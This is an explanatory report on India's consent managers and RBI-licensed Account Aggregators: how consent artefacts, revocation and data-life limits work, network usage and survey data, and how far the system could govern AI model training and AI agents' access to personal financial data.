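# Consent managers as a way to govern AI training and AI agents' access to personal data

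## What a consent manager is and what it is being asked to do

A consent manager is a company through which a person gives organisations permission to use data about her, reviews the permissions she has given, and withdraws them. India created this kind of company by statute in 2023. Its government opened registration on 13 November 2026, as the news agency IANS reported in *Personal data protection* (2026), and people will be able to use consent managers from 13 May 2027. Finance has had a working version of this since 2021, in which companies called Account Aggregators, licensed by the Reserve Bank of India, pass bank statements and other financial records between institutions when the customer agrees.

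The system was designed with fairly ordinary transactions in mind. The *Digital Personal Data Protection Rules, 2025* (2025), detailed regulations from India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY), give an example with two banks. A customer has an account at one bank, and a second bank asks for her statement through the consent manager. She approves the request there and tells her own bank to send the statement, which it does. The consent manager cannot read the statement, but it keeps a record of what she agreed to and what data was shared.

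Suppose the customer runs a small shop and wants a loan from the second bank. Two other requests for her statement are not described in the Rules. One is from a software company that wants to use it, along with those of a few million other people, to train a model that predicts who will repay a loan. The other is from an AI agent (an AI system that carries out a task over many steps by calling other programs and services) that she has set to look for a cheaper loan, and which needs to read her statement to do so. On her phone, all three requests could look much the same, with a name, a document, a purpose and a button. But what happens to the statement after she presses the button is very different in each case, and this causes most of the difficulty in using consent managers to govern AI.

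### What the law means by consent

India's *Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023* calls the shopkeeper the data principal, meaning the individual to whom the personal data relates. European law calls her the data subject. Each bank is a data fiduciary, the Indian term for anyone who decides why and how personal data is processed. The European equivalent is "controller".

The Act's use of "fiduciary" is slightly misleading. In ordinary legal English, a fiduciary, such as a trustee, must put another person's interests ahead of their own. The Act calls every organisation that makes decisions about personal data a "data fiduciary", but the name alone does not impose a duty of loyalty. MeitY's Rules impose that duty on the consent manager, which must act "in a fiduciary capacity" towards the data principal and avoid conflicts of interest with the data fiduciaries whose requests it carries.

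Section 6 of the Act requires consent to be free, specific, informed, unconditional and unambiguous, and given by a clear affirmative action, so silence or a pre-ticked box does not count. (The European list is nearly the same, without "unconditional".) The organisation must first give the person a notice that itemises the data and states the purpose. Her consent then covers only that purpose and the data necessary for it. In the Act's own example, a telemedicine app asks a user for consent to use her data for the medical service and to access her phone's contact list. She agrees to both, but her consent legally covers only the first because the service does not need her contact list.

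If a lender added "and to improve our models" to a loan application, the customer's one tap would probably not cover that use, because a lender can assess a loan without training a model on the applicant's records. It would have to ask separately and say what it was asking for. Under the general principle of purpose limitation, an organisation that collects data for one stated purpose may not use it for another.

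The data principal may also withdraw consent at any time, and withdrawing must be about as easy as consenting was. She bears the consequences, so a shopping site may stop taking her orders. Whatever the organisation lawfully did with the data beforehand remains lawful. After she withdraws, the organisation must stop processing her data within a reasonable time, and make its contractors stop, unless some law permits or requires it to continue. In the Act's example, a phone company emails a customer her bills through a contractor. When she chooses to see them in the app instead, both companies must stop processing her data for the emails. This withdrawal is about as simple as it can be, because each bill is sent separately and the emails can stop with the next one.

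### Where the idea came from

Consent managers began as an answer to a lending problem. The Reserve Bank of India set out rules for Account Aggregators in 2016. *Data Empowerment And Protection Architecture* (2020), a discussion draft from the government's policy think tank, NITI Aayog, presented them as the first application of a much wider design, usually called DEPA after the draft's title.

NITI Aayog started from the figure that 92% of India's small businesses had no access to formal credit, and it put the resulting gap at 20 to 25 trillion rupees. Many of these businesses had years of digital payments and tax invoices that could show a lender they could repay a loan. But the records sat in separate institutions, and sharing them meant getting printouts notarised, giving a stranger a password, or letting someone's software log in and copy the screen. DEPA proposed a new kind of company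 that would pass the customer's permission between these institutions and lenders. The permission would take a standard digital form called the consent artefact, a signed, machine-readable record of which data may go to whom, for what purpose, how often and until when. A lender would connect to the network once instead of striking a separate deal with every bank.

Two remarks in the draft bear directly on AI. NITI Aayog listed, among the benefits of easier sharing, that people could contribute data to "better-designed machine learning models that benefit them". The idea of using the system for AI training was therefore already in the published design, although the draft's detailed case was about credit. NITI Aayog also conceded that "consent cannot be the only backstop", even though DEPA rests on the premise that individuals are the best judges of the right uses of their own data. It called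 consent a powerful first step but left open how much consent could do by itself.

The draft expected the financial version to go live in 2020, and by then seven companies had licences in principle. It launched in 2021. The general version took longer. Consent managers appeared in an earlier Personal Data Protection Bill. *Consent manager framework under India's Personal Data Protection Bill*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, described them as independent entities linking the "information providers" that hold data with the "information users" that want it. That Bill never became law, but Parliament passed its successor, the present Act, in August 2023. The Rules followed in November 2025, after a consultation that drew 6,915 inputs, according to the Press Information Bureau.

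India has two kinds of intermediary that do much the same thing. Account Aggregators handle financial records under the Reserve Bank, and consent managers will handle all kinds of personal data under a new regulator, the Data Protection Board of India. The title of LiveLaw's *One Function, Two Rulebooks* (2026) fairly describes the overlap. Only the Account Aggregators have a track record to examine. No Board members had been announced when consent manager registration opened, as Rijo (2026) noted in *India opens consent manager registration with a ₹2 crore net worth floor*.

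### Cookie banners, consent software and data stores

Most people know digital consent through cookie banners, which a consent manager resembles only superficially. The software behind a banner collects visitors' choices on behalf of the company that installed it, whereas a consent manager owes its duties to the individual. Rijo treats this as the feature that separates India's model from the tools marketers know. A choice made on a banner also normally applies only to that site, while a consent manager is meant to give a person one place to deal with many organisations. According to the law firm King Stubb & Kasiva, Indian law had not offered such a place before.

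A consent manager is easily confused with a "consent management system", which is software that a company runs for itself. MeitY has also published a blueprint for these systems. According to *MeitY releases business requirement document on consent management systems*, from the legal publisher Mondaq, the process starts when a customer requests a service on the company's platform. The platform works out which steps need consent and notifies the system, which then handles the collection, validation, updating, renewal and withdrawal of that consent. A good system may help a company obey the law, but it belongs to the company and covers only that company's dealings.

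A consent manager also does not store documents. The shopkeeper might keep a copy of her statement in a digital locker and use the consent manager to give a bank access to it, but the two services are separate. *Consent Managers under India's DPDP Act and DPDP Rules* (2026), by the law firm AZB & Partners, compares a consent manager to a sealed courier. Consent managers are usually described as "data-blind", meaning that they carry data or permissions without being able to read the data. Another law firm, ELP, uses the same term in its briefing *Consent Manager under the DPDP Act* (2026).

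A data-blind consent manager still learns about the people who use it. MeitY's Rules require it to keep, for at least seven years, a record of every consent a person gives, denies or withdraws, the notices that came with the requests, and each transfer of her data to another organisation. It cannot see the shopkeeper's balance, but it can see that she turned to three lenders in one month and then to a debt adviser. For some people, that record would be more sensitive than a bank statement.

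Lawyers sometimes mention consent managers alongside data trusts, whose trustees make decisions about data for a whole group. Bisani, in *India's Consent Manager Framework*, also distinguishes consent managers from data trusts, and describes a regulated third party that brokers consent on behalf of an individual, who still makes each decision.

No organisation has to work with a consent manager. According to AZB & Partners, data fiduciaries can keep collecting consent directly if they meet the Act's standards for notice, withdrawal and record-keeping. The firm thinks sectors that move a lot of data between institutions, such as finance and health, may adopt consent managers anyway, because they offer a shared way to move data that leaves an audit trail and keeps the user in control. An AI developer that gathers its data some other way has less reason to use them.

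### Training, inference and an agent's access

The word "processing" in the Act covers all three requests, since it includes collection, storage, retrieval, use, combination and sharing. However, the requests have little in common technically.

A machine learning model is a large collection of numbers, called parameters or weights, that turn an input into an output. Training sets those numbers. The software company trains its loan model roughly as follows. The model receives a past customer's statement and predicts whether she repaid. A program compares the prediction with what she actually did and shifts each number slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller. This repeats for millions of statements, usually several times over. The shopkeeper's statement changes a great many numbers by tiny amounts. If the company later deleted its copy of the statement, those changes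 would remain in the model, mixed in with the changes from everyone else's. The finished model may then go to lenders the shopkeeper has never heard of, who will use it to judge other people.

Inference is the use of a finished model. The second bank feeds the shopkeeper's statement into the model and gets a score, and the numbers inside the model don't change. This is much closer to a loan officer reading the file. The bank can then delete the statement, leaving only the score and perhaps a log entry. (Privacy lawyers also use "inference" for a conclusion drawn about a person, and the score is an inference in that sense too.) A company that receives a record for inference has it on its servers and could add it to the next round of training unless law or contract prevents it. The customer would find this hard to detect.

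An agent runs inference on personal data repeatedly, but it also retrieves, stores and shares that data. To fetch the shopkeeper's statement, it needs an access token, a digital key that lets a program use a person's account within stated limits until the key expires or someone cancels it. It might then read the statement, compare it with her rent agreement, save a note for later use, send some figures to four lenders, and fill in an application. She agreed to a goal before the agent chose these steps.

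In their book *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026) list seven states that information passes through as a system works on it: collected, retrieved, transformed, inferred, generated, remembered and acted upon. They argue that older data governance dealt with the first. They also divide what a program may do into data access, inference rights, tool rights and action rights. Access control covers only data access, and the other three need what they call action control, which has to operate at the moment the program acts. For example, consent to share a bank statement covers access to the data, but not whether the agent may commit its user to a five-year loan.

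The Act does not apply to personal data that an individual processes for a personal or domestic purpose, which seems to cover a shopkeeper reading her own statement. But her agent very likely runs on the servers of the company that sells it, and that company may also process the data for its own purposes. Whether the company counts as a data fiduciary could depend on how the service works and what the company does with the data.

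### Reach and binding force

The first test of any proposal to put consent managers in charge of AI's use of personal data is whether the system can reach the data. It can reach the shopkeeper's statement because a known bank holds it under her name and can connect to the network. Much of what AI developers train on falls outside the system. Some of it is on the open web, and the Act does not cover personal data that people have made public themselves. The Act's example is a woman who shares details about herself while blogging. Other data is held by organisations that ask for consent directly or rely on a use the Act permits without consent. An agent can also bypass the system if its user gives it her banking password.

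The other test is whether the permission still binds once someone has used the data. This is not much of a problem for the loan, because if the shopkeeper withdraws after the bank has made its decision, the bank has a file it can stop using. For the trained model, the Act gives no plain answer. Training done before she withdrew remains lawful. Whether the company still processes her personal data each time it runs the model depends on whether anything in the millions of numbers adjusted in training counts as data about her, which both lawyers and engineers can dispute. If she cancels the agent's key, it will not read the statement again, but the four lenders will still have her figures, and she will still owe the money if the agent has already taken out the loan.

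## How a request, a transfer and a withdrawal work

The rules that Account Aggregators follow at each step are public. The Reserve Bank of India (2025) replaced its 2016 directions in November 2025, and the new directions set out what an aggregator may do and what a consent must contain. ReBIT, the Reserve Bank's technology company, defines the messages in its *NBFC-Account Aggregator (AA) API Specification* (2023). An API, or application programming interface, is a fixed set of messages that programs exchange. The network's industry body, Sahamati (2026), adds more detailed rules in a code of conduct.

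Each transfer involves a bank that holds the records and a lender that wants them, which communicate only through an aggregator. The lender must be registered with a financial regulator, and an unregulated parent company cannot join on its subsidiary's behalf. The software company that wanted the shopkeeper's statement to train its loan model therefore could not request it through this system unless it was registered too.

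### From the request to the signature

The shopkeeper first registers with an aggregator and links her bank account. The aggregator sends the bank her mobile number, and the bank returns partly hidden account numbers with a reference for each. Since July 2026, banks must also match her tax number if they have it on file. The bank can then send her a code, which she gives to the aggregator, and the aggregator passes it back to prove that the account is hers. The aggregator never handles her banking password, because the Reserve Bank forbids it from asking for one.

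When a customer applies for a loan, the lender sends the aggregator a signed request that lists the data it wants and the terms. The aggregator replies with a ticket number, which the lender can use to check whether she has decided. The aggregator shows her the request, and she picks the accounts and approves or rejects it. She must do this in software that the aggregator owns, but the lender may help design the screens. Under Sahamati's code, the lender can also learn at which step a customer gave up.

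If she approves, the aggregator creates the consent artefact, signs it, gives it an identifier and sends a copy to the bank. The lender can also fetch a copy. Anyone with the aggregator's public key can use the signature to confirm that the aggregator issued the artefact and that nobody has altered it since.

However, the aggregator, not the shopkeeper, signs the artefact, so it proves only that a licensed company vouches for her consent. How reliable that assurance is depends on how well the aggregator checked who was holding the phone.

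### What the consent artefact contains

Sahamati's *AA API Specification* gives the full contents of each message. The artefact has more than fifteen fields, and the table groups the main ones by who can hold the lender to them.

| Field | What it sets | Who can hold the lender to it |
|---|---|---|
| Customer, recipient and accounts | Whose data may go to whom, and from which accounts | Aggregator and bank |
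| Data types | Deposits, mutual funds, tax returns and so on | Aggregator and bank |
| Level of detail | Profile, summary or individual transactions | Aggregator and bank |
| Date range | The period the records may cover, which can extend into the future | Aggregator and bank |
| Filter | For example, only transactions above a chosen amount | Aggregator and bank |
| Fetch type and frequency | One-off or recurring, and how often | Aggregator and bank |
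| Start and expiry | When the consent begins and ends | Aggregator and bank |
| Mode | Whether the lender may view, store, query or stream the data | Only the lender itself |
| Purpose | A numerical code and a sentence for the customer | Only the lender itself |
| Data life | How long the lender may use the raw data | Only the lender itself |

The aggregator and the bank can check only the fields that describe what leaves the bank, not those that describe what happens afterwards on the lender's own computers. The mode field is the clearest example. Unacores' *API Version Update*, a technology provider's documentation, lists four possible values for it, and Sahamati's sample request uses "view". But the lender receives a complete file and decrypts it on its own servers, so nothing in the message can stop it from keeping data it was only supposed to view.

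ReBIT maintains five purpose codes, and each covers many uses. Sahamati narrows them with templates that cap the other fields for each kind of use. Sahamati's *Fair Use Explained* (2025) gives the template for a loan application, which uses purpose code 103 and allows one fetch of up to 14 months of records. The consent and the data life can each last at most a month. According to Sahamati (2024), the limit is 14 months because lenders need 13 completed months to analyse trends and may take consent in the middle of a month.

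Sahamati's *Fair Use Template Library* lists monitoring a borrower's account after the loan as a separate purpose, with its own code, 104. Neither the code nor the sentence shown to the customer for a loan application mentions training a model.

### The check, the encryption and the log

To fetch the statement, the lender sends the aggregator the consent's identifier and signature, the dates it wants and a public encryption key. The aggregator compares the request with the signed artefact and forwards the request to the bank. The bank then compares it with the copy of the artefact it received earlier. It must check that the consent is valid, that the dates and usage match, and that the aggregator is who it claims to be. ReBIT specifies that the bank processes the request only if these checks succeed.

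The bank signs the statement and encrypts it so that the lender can read it and the aggregator cannot. The bank and the lender set up the encryption with a Diffie–Hellman key exchange, which lets two parties arrive at the same secret while a third carries every message between them. Both start from a public value *G*, a point on a standard mathematical curve. The lender picks a secret number *a* and sends *aG*, which is *G* added to itself *a* times under the curve's rule of addition. The bank picks a secret number *b* and sends *bG*. The lender then computes *a*(*bG*) and the bank computes *b*(*aG*), which are the same point, and both use it to make the key for an ordinary cipher. The aggregator sees *aG* and *bG*, but to find the key it would have to recover *a* or *b*, and the scheme relies on that being impractical.

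The lender's public key reaches the bank through the aggregator, so the bank also has to be sure that the key is the lender's. An aggregator that swapped in its own key could decrypt the statement, read it and encrypt it again for the lender. This is a familiar weakness of Diffie–Hellman, and the bank would usually guard against it by checking the lender's signature on the key. The Reserve Bank also bars aggregators from holding customers' financial information, and Sahamati's code says that "under no circumstances" may they decrypt it on their servers, even when a customer is fetching her own records. In that case, her phone decrypts the records. She can then save the file and give it to anyone, including an AI agent, and no consent artefact covers what happens to it next.

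The bank logs each request and how it responded, and sends that log to the aggregator. The consent record shows how many times the lender has used the consent and when it last did so. The aggregator must let the shopkeeper see her consents and which companies received her data.

### The principles behind the design

The designers of DEPA, the architecture behind this system, wanted consent to be open, revocable, granular, auditable and secure, and to come with notice. NITI Aayog presented this as a replacement for "terms and conditions forms providing blanket consent". The messages meet these aims to varying degrees.

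Because the specification is public and everyone uses the same one, a lender that implements it can work with any aggregator. But the aggregators don't share records with each other, so a customer who uses two of them has two separate lists of consents to manage.

The consent artefact can limit a lender to one account, one kind of record and a few months, but the lender chooses those limits. Setu, which connects companies to the network, explains in *Which banks/insurers/securities institutions are FIPs and FIUs on the AA framework?* that the customer can choose which accounts to include but must otherwise accept or reject the request as it is. Sahamati's templates matter because they restrain the lender where the customer has no bargaining power.

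The code forbids irrevocable consent. The Reserve Bank requires aggregators to let a customer revoke all or part of a consent, and the bank receives a new artefact after a change. Closing her account with the aggregator revokes all her consents at once.

Auditing relies on the signatures and logs already described. Each artefact must contain an address that receives a notice whenever someone uses the artefact. Sahamati also tells aggregators to notify customers regularly about recurring fetches, but lets them choose the form and timing. One aggregator's customers could therefore get clear reminders that a lender collects their data every month, while another's could easily forget it.

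### A loan, two monthly fetches and a withdrawal

Suppose the shopkeeper applies for a twelve-month loan on 1 June 2027, and the lender wants a year of statements when she applies and monthly updates while she repays. The lender needs two consents, because Sahamati treats assessing a loan and monitoring it as different purposes. The application consent covers 1 June 2026 to 31 May 2027 and allows one fetch. The monitoring consent covers the coming year and allows a fetch on the first of each month from July 2027 to May 2028.

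The lender fetches the twelve months of data, approves the loan and pays it out. It may start monitoring only after that. On 1 July it collects June's transactions, and on 1 August July's. The code allows only new records on each recurring fetch, with up to a week of overlap to catch late corrections.

On 2 August she decides to withdraw her consent. She can go directly to the aggregator or start from the lender's app, which must either send her to the aggregator or explain how to get there. If her aggregator were Onemoney, one of the licensed ones, she would log in to its site with a code sent to her phone, open her list of active consents, select the lender, press "Revoke" and confirm. The aggregator then marks the consent as revoked and notifies both the bank and the lender.

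Revoking consent stops the nine remaining fetches. If the lender's software asks for the August transactions on 1 September, the aggregator and the bank both have a record of the revocation, and either can refuse. This works without the lender's cooperation, so it is a much stronger form of withdrawal than an email asking a company to stop.

However, she withdrew only the monitoring consent. Lenders can ask for another consent for debt collection, which they may use only when a payment is more than a day overdue. If she approved one of those in June and hasn't withdrawn it, the lender can still look at her account when she falls that far behind.

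The lender also keeps the fourteen months of transactions it has already collected in three deliveries. Onemoney tells customers that after revocation the lender "will no longer have access to your financial data", but the lender loses access only to her account at the bank and still has its copies of the data.

The lender's permission to use those copies was already running out. Their data life was one month, which is the maximum for loan applications and the period Sahamati (2024) also sets for monitoring. The lender should therefore have stopped using the twelve-month file around the start of July and June's transactions around the start of August. Her withdrawal ends its use of July's transactions early, unless some law lets it continue. But Sahamati interprets deletion at the end of a data life as a "soft delete", in which the lender stops using the file but may archive it for as long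 as its legal duties require.

Under Indian law, the lender must still keep the file. MeitY's Rules require a company to retain personal data and the logs of its processing for at least a year after the processing, and to make sure its contractors do the same. In the Rules' own example, an e-book seller must keep a customer's order details even after she deletes her account. So in August 2027 the lender has copies of the shopkeeper's transactions in its archive, its cloud provider probably has copies too, and these should stay there until at least the summer of 2028. Her own bank has the originals, and the aggregator has only a record of who asked for the data and when.

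The lender also has whatever it worked out from the statements. It may have estimated her monthly sales and lowest balance, listed her other debts, given her a credit score and set her interest rate. Monitoring may have added a warning that deposits fell in July. Sahamati defines data life as the period for using the *raw* data, so the field sets no end date for any of these. The aggregator doesn't know they exist, and the message telling the lender about her withdrawal contains only the consent's identifier and its new status. If the lender also used her transactions to adjust its scoring model, the logs would still contain the same three fetches and one revocation.

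### What the system enforces and what it only records

The protocol controls whether data is sent. Two separate companies check each request against the signed consent artefact, so neither has to trust the lender's account of what the customer agreed to. But the artefact only records the lender's promise about how it will use the data and how long it will keep it. Because the lender signed a request stating both, the aggregator's signed copy could be strong evidence against it in a dispute.

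The promise does carry legal weight. The Reserve Bank's directions bar both the aggregator and the lender from using or disclosing the information except as the artefact specifies. Sahamati's code goes further and forbids "wrapper" consents. For example, a lender that collects data to monitor a loan may not get the customer's consent elsewhere in its app to use the same data to sell her other products. The same reasoning seems to rule out a clause in the loan agreement that lets the lender train models on the data.

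None of this helps unless someone notices the breach. When a lender uses data for a purpose the customer didn't agree to, it does so on its own computers. Sahamati relies on checklists, a review when members join and public dashboards, and it says that punitive measures are outside the scope of its code. A customer who suspects a breach can complain to the aggregator or to the Reserve Bank's ombudsman. A sales call that mentions her balance might make her suspicious, but she would have no reason to suspect that the lender had used her data to make its scoring model slightly better.

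The limit also affects fetches. Suppose the shopkeeper repays early and forgets to revoke the monitoring consent. The purpose is over, but the artefact is still valid, and neither the bank nor the aggregator knows about the repayment, so their checks would pass. Because the protocol can't stop these fetches, Sahamati requires the lender to offer her a way to revoke and, if she doesn't revoke, to block further fetches in its own systems.

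Even if an artefact included a code for "no model training", the bank still could not see whether the lender obeyed it. To enforce a purpose, someone other than the lender must control the environment where the lender processes the data. This is the idea behind a clean room, a computing environment isolated by hardware in which parties can process data without seeing it or taking it out.

### How the 2025 consent manager differs

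Data passes through an Account Aggregator, but it does not have to pass through a consent manager under MeitY's Rules. In the Rules' example of the two banks, the customer's bank sends the statement directly to the other.

A company that relayed encrypted files, as an aggregator does, would presumably satisfy the Rules too, because it could not read them. Data may therefore pass through a consent manager, but it does not have to.

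This weakens withdrawal in practice, even though the legal right is the same. When the shopkeeper revokes a consent at an aggregator, the aggregator can refuse to carry the next statement. A consent manager that does not carry the data can only pass on her decision, and if the bank's software ignores the message, the statement still goes out. The consent manager also depends on one of the organisations to report each transfer for its records.

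Many of the consents a consent manager handles will involve no data transfer. A shopping app might ask through the consent manager to use purchase records that the app already holds, and an AI company might ask to train on its users' old conversations. If a user later withdrew consent, no intermediary could block the company from using the data, because the company would already have it.

The format is also less settled. The Rules do not require a date range, a frequency or an expiry date, although the Data Protection Board may publish technical standards that do. MeitY's 2025 blueprint for the consent software that companies run themselves gives some idea of a less detailed record. According to the law firm JSA (2025), its main contents are the user, the purpose, the session, the time and the method of consent. A bank could use such a record to confirm that the shopkeeper agreed to something,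 but not to reject a request for five years of statements when she had agreed to share only one year.

The general version, however, is open to many more organisations, because any data fiduciary that joins a consent manager's platform can send requests through it, even if no financial regulator supervises that fiduciary. The software company with the loan model could join and ask the shopkeeper for her statement. If she agreed and later changed her mind, the consent manager would notify the company, but stopping would be up to the company.

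## What the record of working consent systems shows

Account Aggregators have been running for five years. By 2 September 2026, customers had linked more than 310 million accounts and institutions had collected data under more than 500 million consents, according to Sahamati's *Account Aggregator Crosses 500 Million Consents* (2026). IANS's *New fee-sharing, reconciliation rules kick in for India's Account Aggregator network* (2026) reports 620 million consents and 7 billion data deliveries by 30 October.

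The number of people is much smaller. Sahamati, the industry body, estimated in its January 2026 newsletter (*Varta*, 2026) that 40 to 50 million customers had used a financial service through the network. The network had fulfilled 390 million consents by then, or roughly eight to ten per customer.

Most of the activity is lending. Sahamati estimates that lenders used the network for 36.8 million loans worth 3.82 trillion rupees in the year to March 2026, or 8.4% of India's retail and small-business lending by value. Sahamati's *Credit Reimagined* (2026) explains the method. For the half-year to September 2025, 16 lenders with 63.6% of the lending consents reported 934 billion rupees of loans. Sahamati scaled this up to 1.47 trillion, assuming the other lenders lent about as much per consent. The estimate includes every loan for which a lender collected data through the network, even if the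 lender would have made the loan anyway.

NITI Aayog originally argued for the system as a way to get credit to small businesses. In that half-year, unsecured business loans made up 10.8% of the lending by value and 2.3% by number. Nearly half of the loans were for consumer durables, such as fridges and phones. Sahamati also reports that women took out 19.8% of the loans and first-time borrowers 18.2%. It gives no matching shares for loans made without the network, so these figures can't show whether the network widened access.

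### Requests that come to nothing

By mid-2026, institutions had raised about 1,972 million consent requests and the network had fulfilled about 493 million, according to the June edition of Sahamati's *Varta* (2026). About three in four requests were therefore not fulfilled. These totals alone do not show how many requests customers refused, so they are not good evidence that customers are making real choices.

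However, Sahamati's *Ecosystem Dashboard* counts a request as successful only if the data arrives. If the shopkeeper says yes and her bank's server then fails, her request is counted the same way as one she rejected. Sahamati's *Account Aggregator Ecosystem* (2025), a presentation for lenders, lists many reasons the data may not arrive. Her bank may not be on the network. She may have to register with an aggregator she has never heard of and enter up to three one-time codes that are easy to mix up. If the request covers accounts at two banks and one bank does not respond, the whole fetch fails. The presentation also advises lenders to send a new request immediately after a rejection, so a single loan application can add several requests to the total.

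*Credit Reimagined* reports a very different success rate of 65 to 70%, up from 35 to 40% earlier. These percentages are hard to reconcile with the totals. Even at a constant 35%, 493 million fulfilled consents would have taken about 1,410 million requests, over 500 million fewer than the network recorded. Either the percentages cover a narrower set of requests, or the earlier rate was much lower than 35%. Neither the percentages nor the totals separate refusals from failures.

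A lender typically works with four or five aggregators at most, and many applicants give up because they are registered with a different one. The Reserve Bank has told aggregators to become interoperable by 31 December 2026, according to Business Standard's *Interoperability within AA network may reduce drop-offs at lender's end* (2026). If that works, the share of fulfilled requests should rise even if nobody becomes more willing to share data.

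### Data that moves without a new decision

In June 2026 the network delivered data about 295 million times and fulfilled about 19 million new consents, a ratio of more than 15 to 1. This ratio isn't the average number of deliveries per consent, because many of June's deliveries came from consents that customers had given months earlier, and one consent can cover several accounts.

The ratio does show that most data moves without a fresh decision by the customer. Even if every new consent in June led to one delivery, another 276 million deliveries, or 94% of the total, came from older consents, repeat fetches or additional accounts. Investment advisers probably account for many of these. Their share of consents rose from 10% to 23% between the financial years ending in March 2024 and March 2025. Sahamati's *Consents Template Library for the AA ecosystem* (2024) allowed apps that analyse a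 user's spending and investments to make up to 45 fetches under a one-year consent. An AI agent that regularly checked its user's bank account would need the same kind of standing permission.

Standing permissions make withdrawal important, but there are no published withdrawal rates for the Indian network. Sahamati publishes totals for linked accounts, requests, fulfilled consents and deliveries, but not for revoked consents or for how many of the 620 million are still active. An overall withdrawal rate would be of little use, because consents for loan applications expire within a month and customers have little reason to revoke them. A rate for personal finance apps and loan monitoring, where access can last for years, would be more useful, though a low rate could mean either that customers are satisfied or that they have forgotten about the consent.

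### What customers know

The best evidence on customers comes from two surveys by CGAP, a financial inclusion research group based at the World Bank. *Trust and Awareness Will Be Key for Open Finance Adoption in India* draws on interviews with a nationally representative sample of about 2,000 smartphone users, conducted between November 2023 and January 2024. Only 12% recognised either the term "Account Aggregator" or a description of the service. About 20% were willing to share financial data with another bank in return for benefits. Among people who didn't want to use an aggregator, 73% said they were uncomfortable with a third party, which the designers had added to protect customers.

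CGAP repeated the exercise with Sahamati in late 2024, interviewing 1,860 smartphone users in person. CGAP's *Convenience Drives Rapid Adoption of Account Aggregators in India* reports a large improvement:

| | 2023 survey | 2024 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Had heard of the service | 12% | 30% |
| Would consider sharing data for a better loan offer | 33% | 71% |
| Recent loan applicants who recalled being offered it | 29% | 38% |
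| Recent loan applicants who recalled using it | 10% | 21% |

The 30% covers only people who had not used an aggregator for a loan. Awareness also grew unevenly. CGAP (2025) reports that 35% of men and 25% of women had heard of the service in 2024, and that the gap had widened from three points to ten. Among people without upper secondary education, 18% had heard of it.

Most people who used the service liked it, and 85% of those who had shared data this way for a loan called the experience good or very good. The surveys measured recognition, willingness and satisfaction, but their published results don't show whether users could say what they had agreed to, how long it would last or how to end it. A borrower could rate the experience highly without knowing that the lender may fetch her transactions every month for the next five years.

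Ashwini Kumar Tewari, a managing director of State Bank of India, the country's largest lender, told an industry event in December 2025 that "nobody understands the fine print" and that customers "give a single consent for everything", according to PTI's *SBI MD* (2025). Tewari offered no data, and the network's rules forbid a single consent for several purposes. But State Bank of India uses the network heavily, so the remark may well describe what happens in practice. Two days later, Sahamati's *Official Statement on the Account Aggregator Consent Mechanism* (2025) welcomed the comments, did not dispute them, and promised to discuss further safeguards.

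### Whether a borrower can refuse

India's Department of Financial Services, in *Account Aggregator Framework*, calls registration "fully voluntary", but a lender may turn down a borrower who declines. In CGAP's 2024 survey, most borrowers who shared bank data did so to get a larger loan or a better rate. For one in five, the lender would not consider the loan without the data.

That survey answer was about the bank statement, not how it reached the lender, so some of those borrowers could probably have sent it another way. Many borrowers still do. *Credit Reimagined* includes one technology provider's rough breakdown for retail loans only, in which lenders received 47% of bank statements as PDFs or scans, 37% through Account Aggregators, and 16% through net banking, where software logs in to the customer's account. So a borrower can often refuse to use the aggregator but can't easily withhold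 the statement.

A borrower who refuses the aggregator may end up with less control over her data. If she sends a PDF statement instead, it has no expiry date and she can't cancel it, and if she shares her password, she gives away far more than a statement. But a PDF covers her account only up to the day she sends it, while the aggregator lets a lender fetch new data later. Of 16 lenders that Sahamati surveyed, 12 used the aggregator to monitor borrowers and seven used it to collect debts. Refusing would matter most for these later fetches, but Sahamati doesn't report how many borrowers refuse them or whether those who do lose the loan.

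Lenders also have reasons to steer customers. In its presentation, Sahamati tells them to make the aggregator the default way of collecting data and to give sales staff incentives to get customers to use it. These practices are not unusual in retail finance, but they make a fulfilled consent weak evidence that the customer chose freely.

The shopkeeper should find it easier to refuse a request to train a model on her statement. But she would have to know that her loan didn't depend on agreeing, and the request could arrive minutes after one she had no real option to refuse.

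### Limits that the industry set for itself

The network's fair-use standards restrict what lenders can ask for, even if the customer would agree to more. The Paypers' *Sahamati launches a data sharing transparency initiative* reported that Sahamati began work on the standards in response to concerns about unfair use of data. Sahamati published its library of templates in 2024, and the library now has 15.

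At first the network relied on companies to follow the templates. Since 1 June 2025, aggregators have checked every consent request and data fetch against the templates and rejected any that exceed the limits, according to Sahamati's *Common FAQs on Fair Use Template Library*. The companies that receive the data proposed most of the limits, and a Sahamati committee approved them. Some of the limits are generous. A lender may monitor a borrower's account for the length of the loan or five years, whichever is shorter, and a consent for debt collection can last up to eight years.

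In its January 2026 newsletter, Sahamati reported that monthly fetches had fallen by 22.5% while the number of consents kept growing, and it credited the fair-use standards. This is plausible because rejecting oversized requests would have this effect. But Sahamati didn't say which months it was comparing or try to rule out other causes, such as a batch of old consents expiring.

Total fetches have since risen again. Free Press Journal's *RBI To Make Account Aggregators Interoperable, Allow CAS Bank Deposits* reports 266 million deliveries for February 2026 and 352 million for August.

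| Month (2026) | New consents | Deliveries of data | Deliveries per new consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 21.7 million | 287 million | 13 |
| June | 19 million | 295 million | 15–16 |
| August | 27.9 million | 352 million | 13 |

If the 22.5% fall ended at January's level, the earlier peak was about 370 million a month, and August came close to it. Deliveries per new consent were about the same in August as in January, so the recovery seems to come from more people using the network rather than from companies fetching more about each of them. The standards may therefore have had a lasting effect on how much companies collect per customer. (The January and June figures are Sahamati's and the August ones may use a slightly different count, so small differences mean little.)

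This is probably the clearest success in the network's record, and it came from limits that a committee set for everyone rather than from individual customers making better decisions. The aggregators could enforce those limits because the data had to pass through their systems.

The limits don't cover what happens to data after delivery. Jain's *Tech Tools to Facilitate and Manage Consent* identified this problem before the network launched. Between November 2020 and January 2021, Jain interviewed eleven people who had designed, adopted or criticised the system, for the Internet Democracy Project, an Indian research group. Jain judged Account Aggregators a notable improvement on earlier ways of getting consent, but found no technology or regulatory method for checking how lenders used the data. India has since passed a data protection law, and the network has added its code of conduct and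 templates, but there is still no technical way to check what lenders do with the data.

L&T Finance, a large lender, told Sahamati that it feeds consented data directly into AI systems that assess loans. It may be using the data only for inference, or also for training. Sahamati's statistics don't separate the two uses, so the public record doesn't show how much of the data from 620 million consents has been used to train models.

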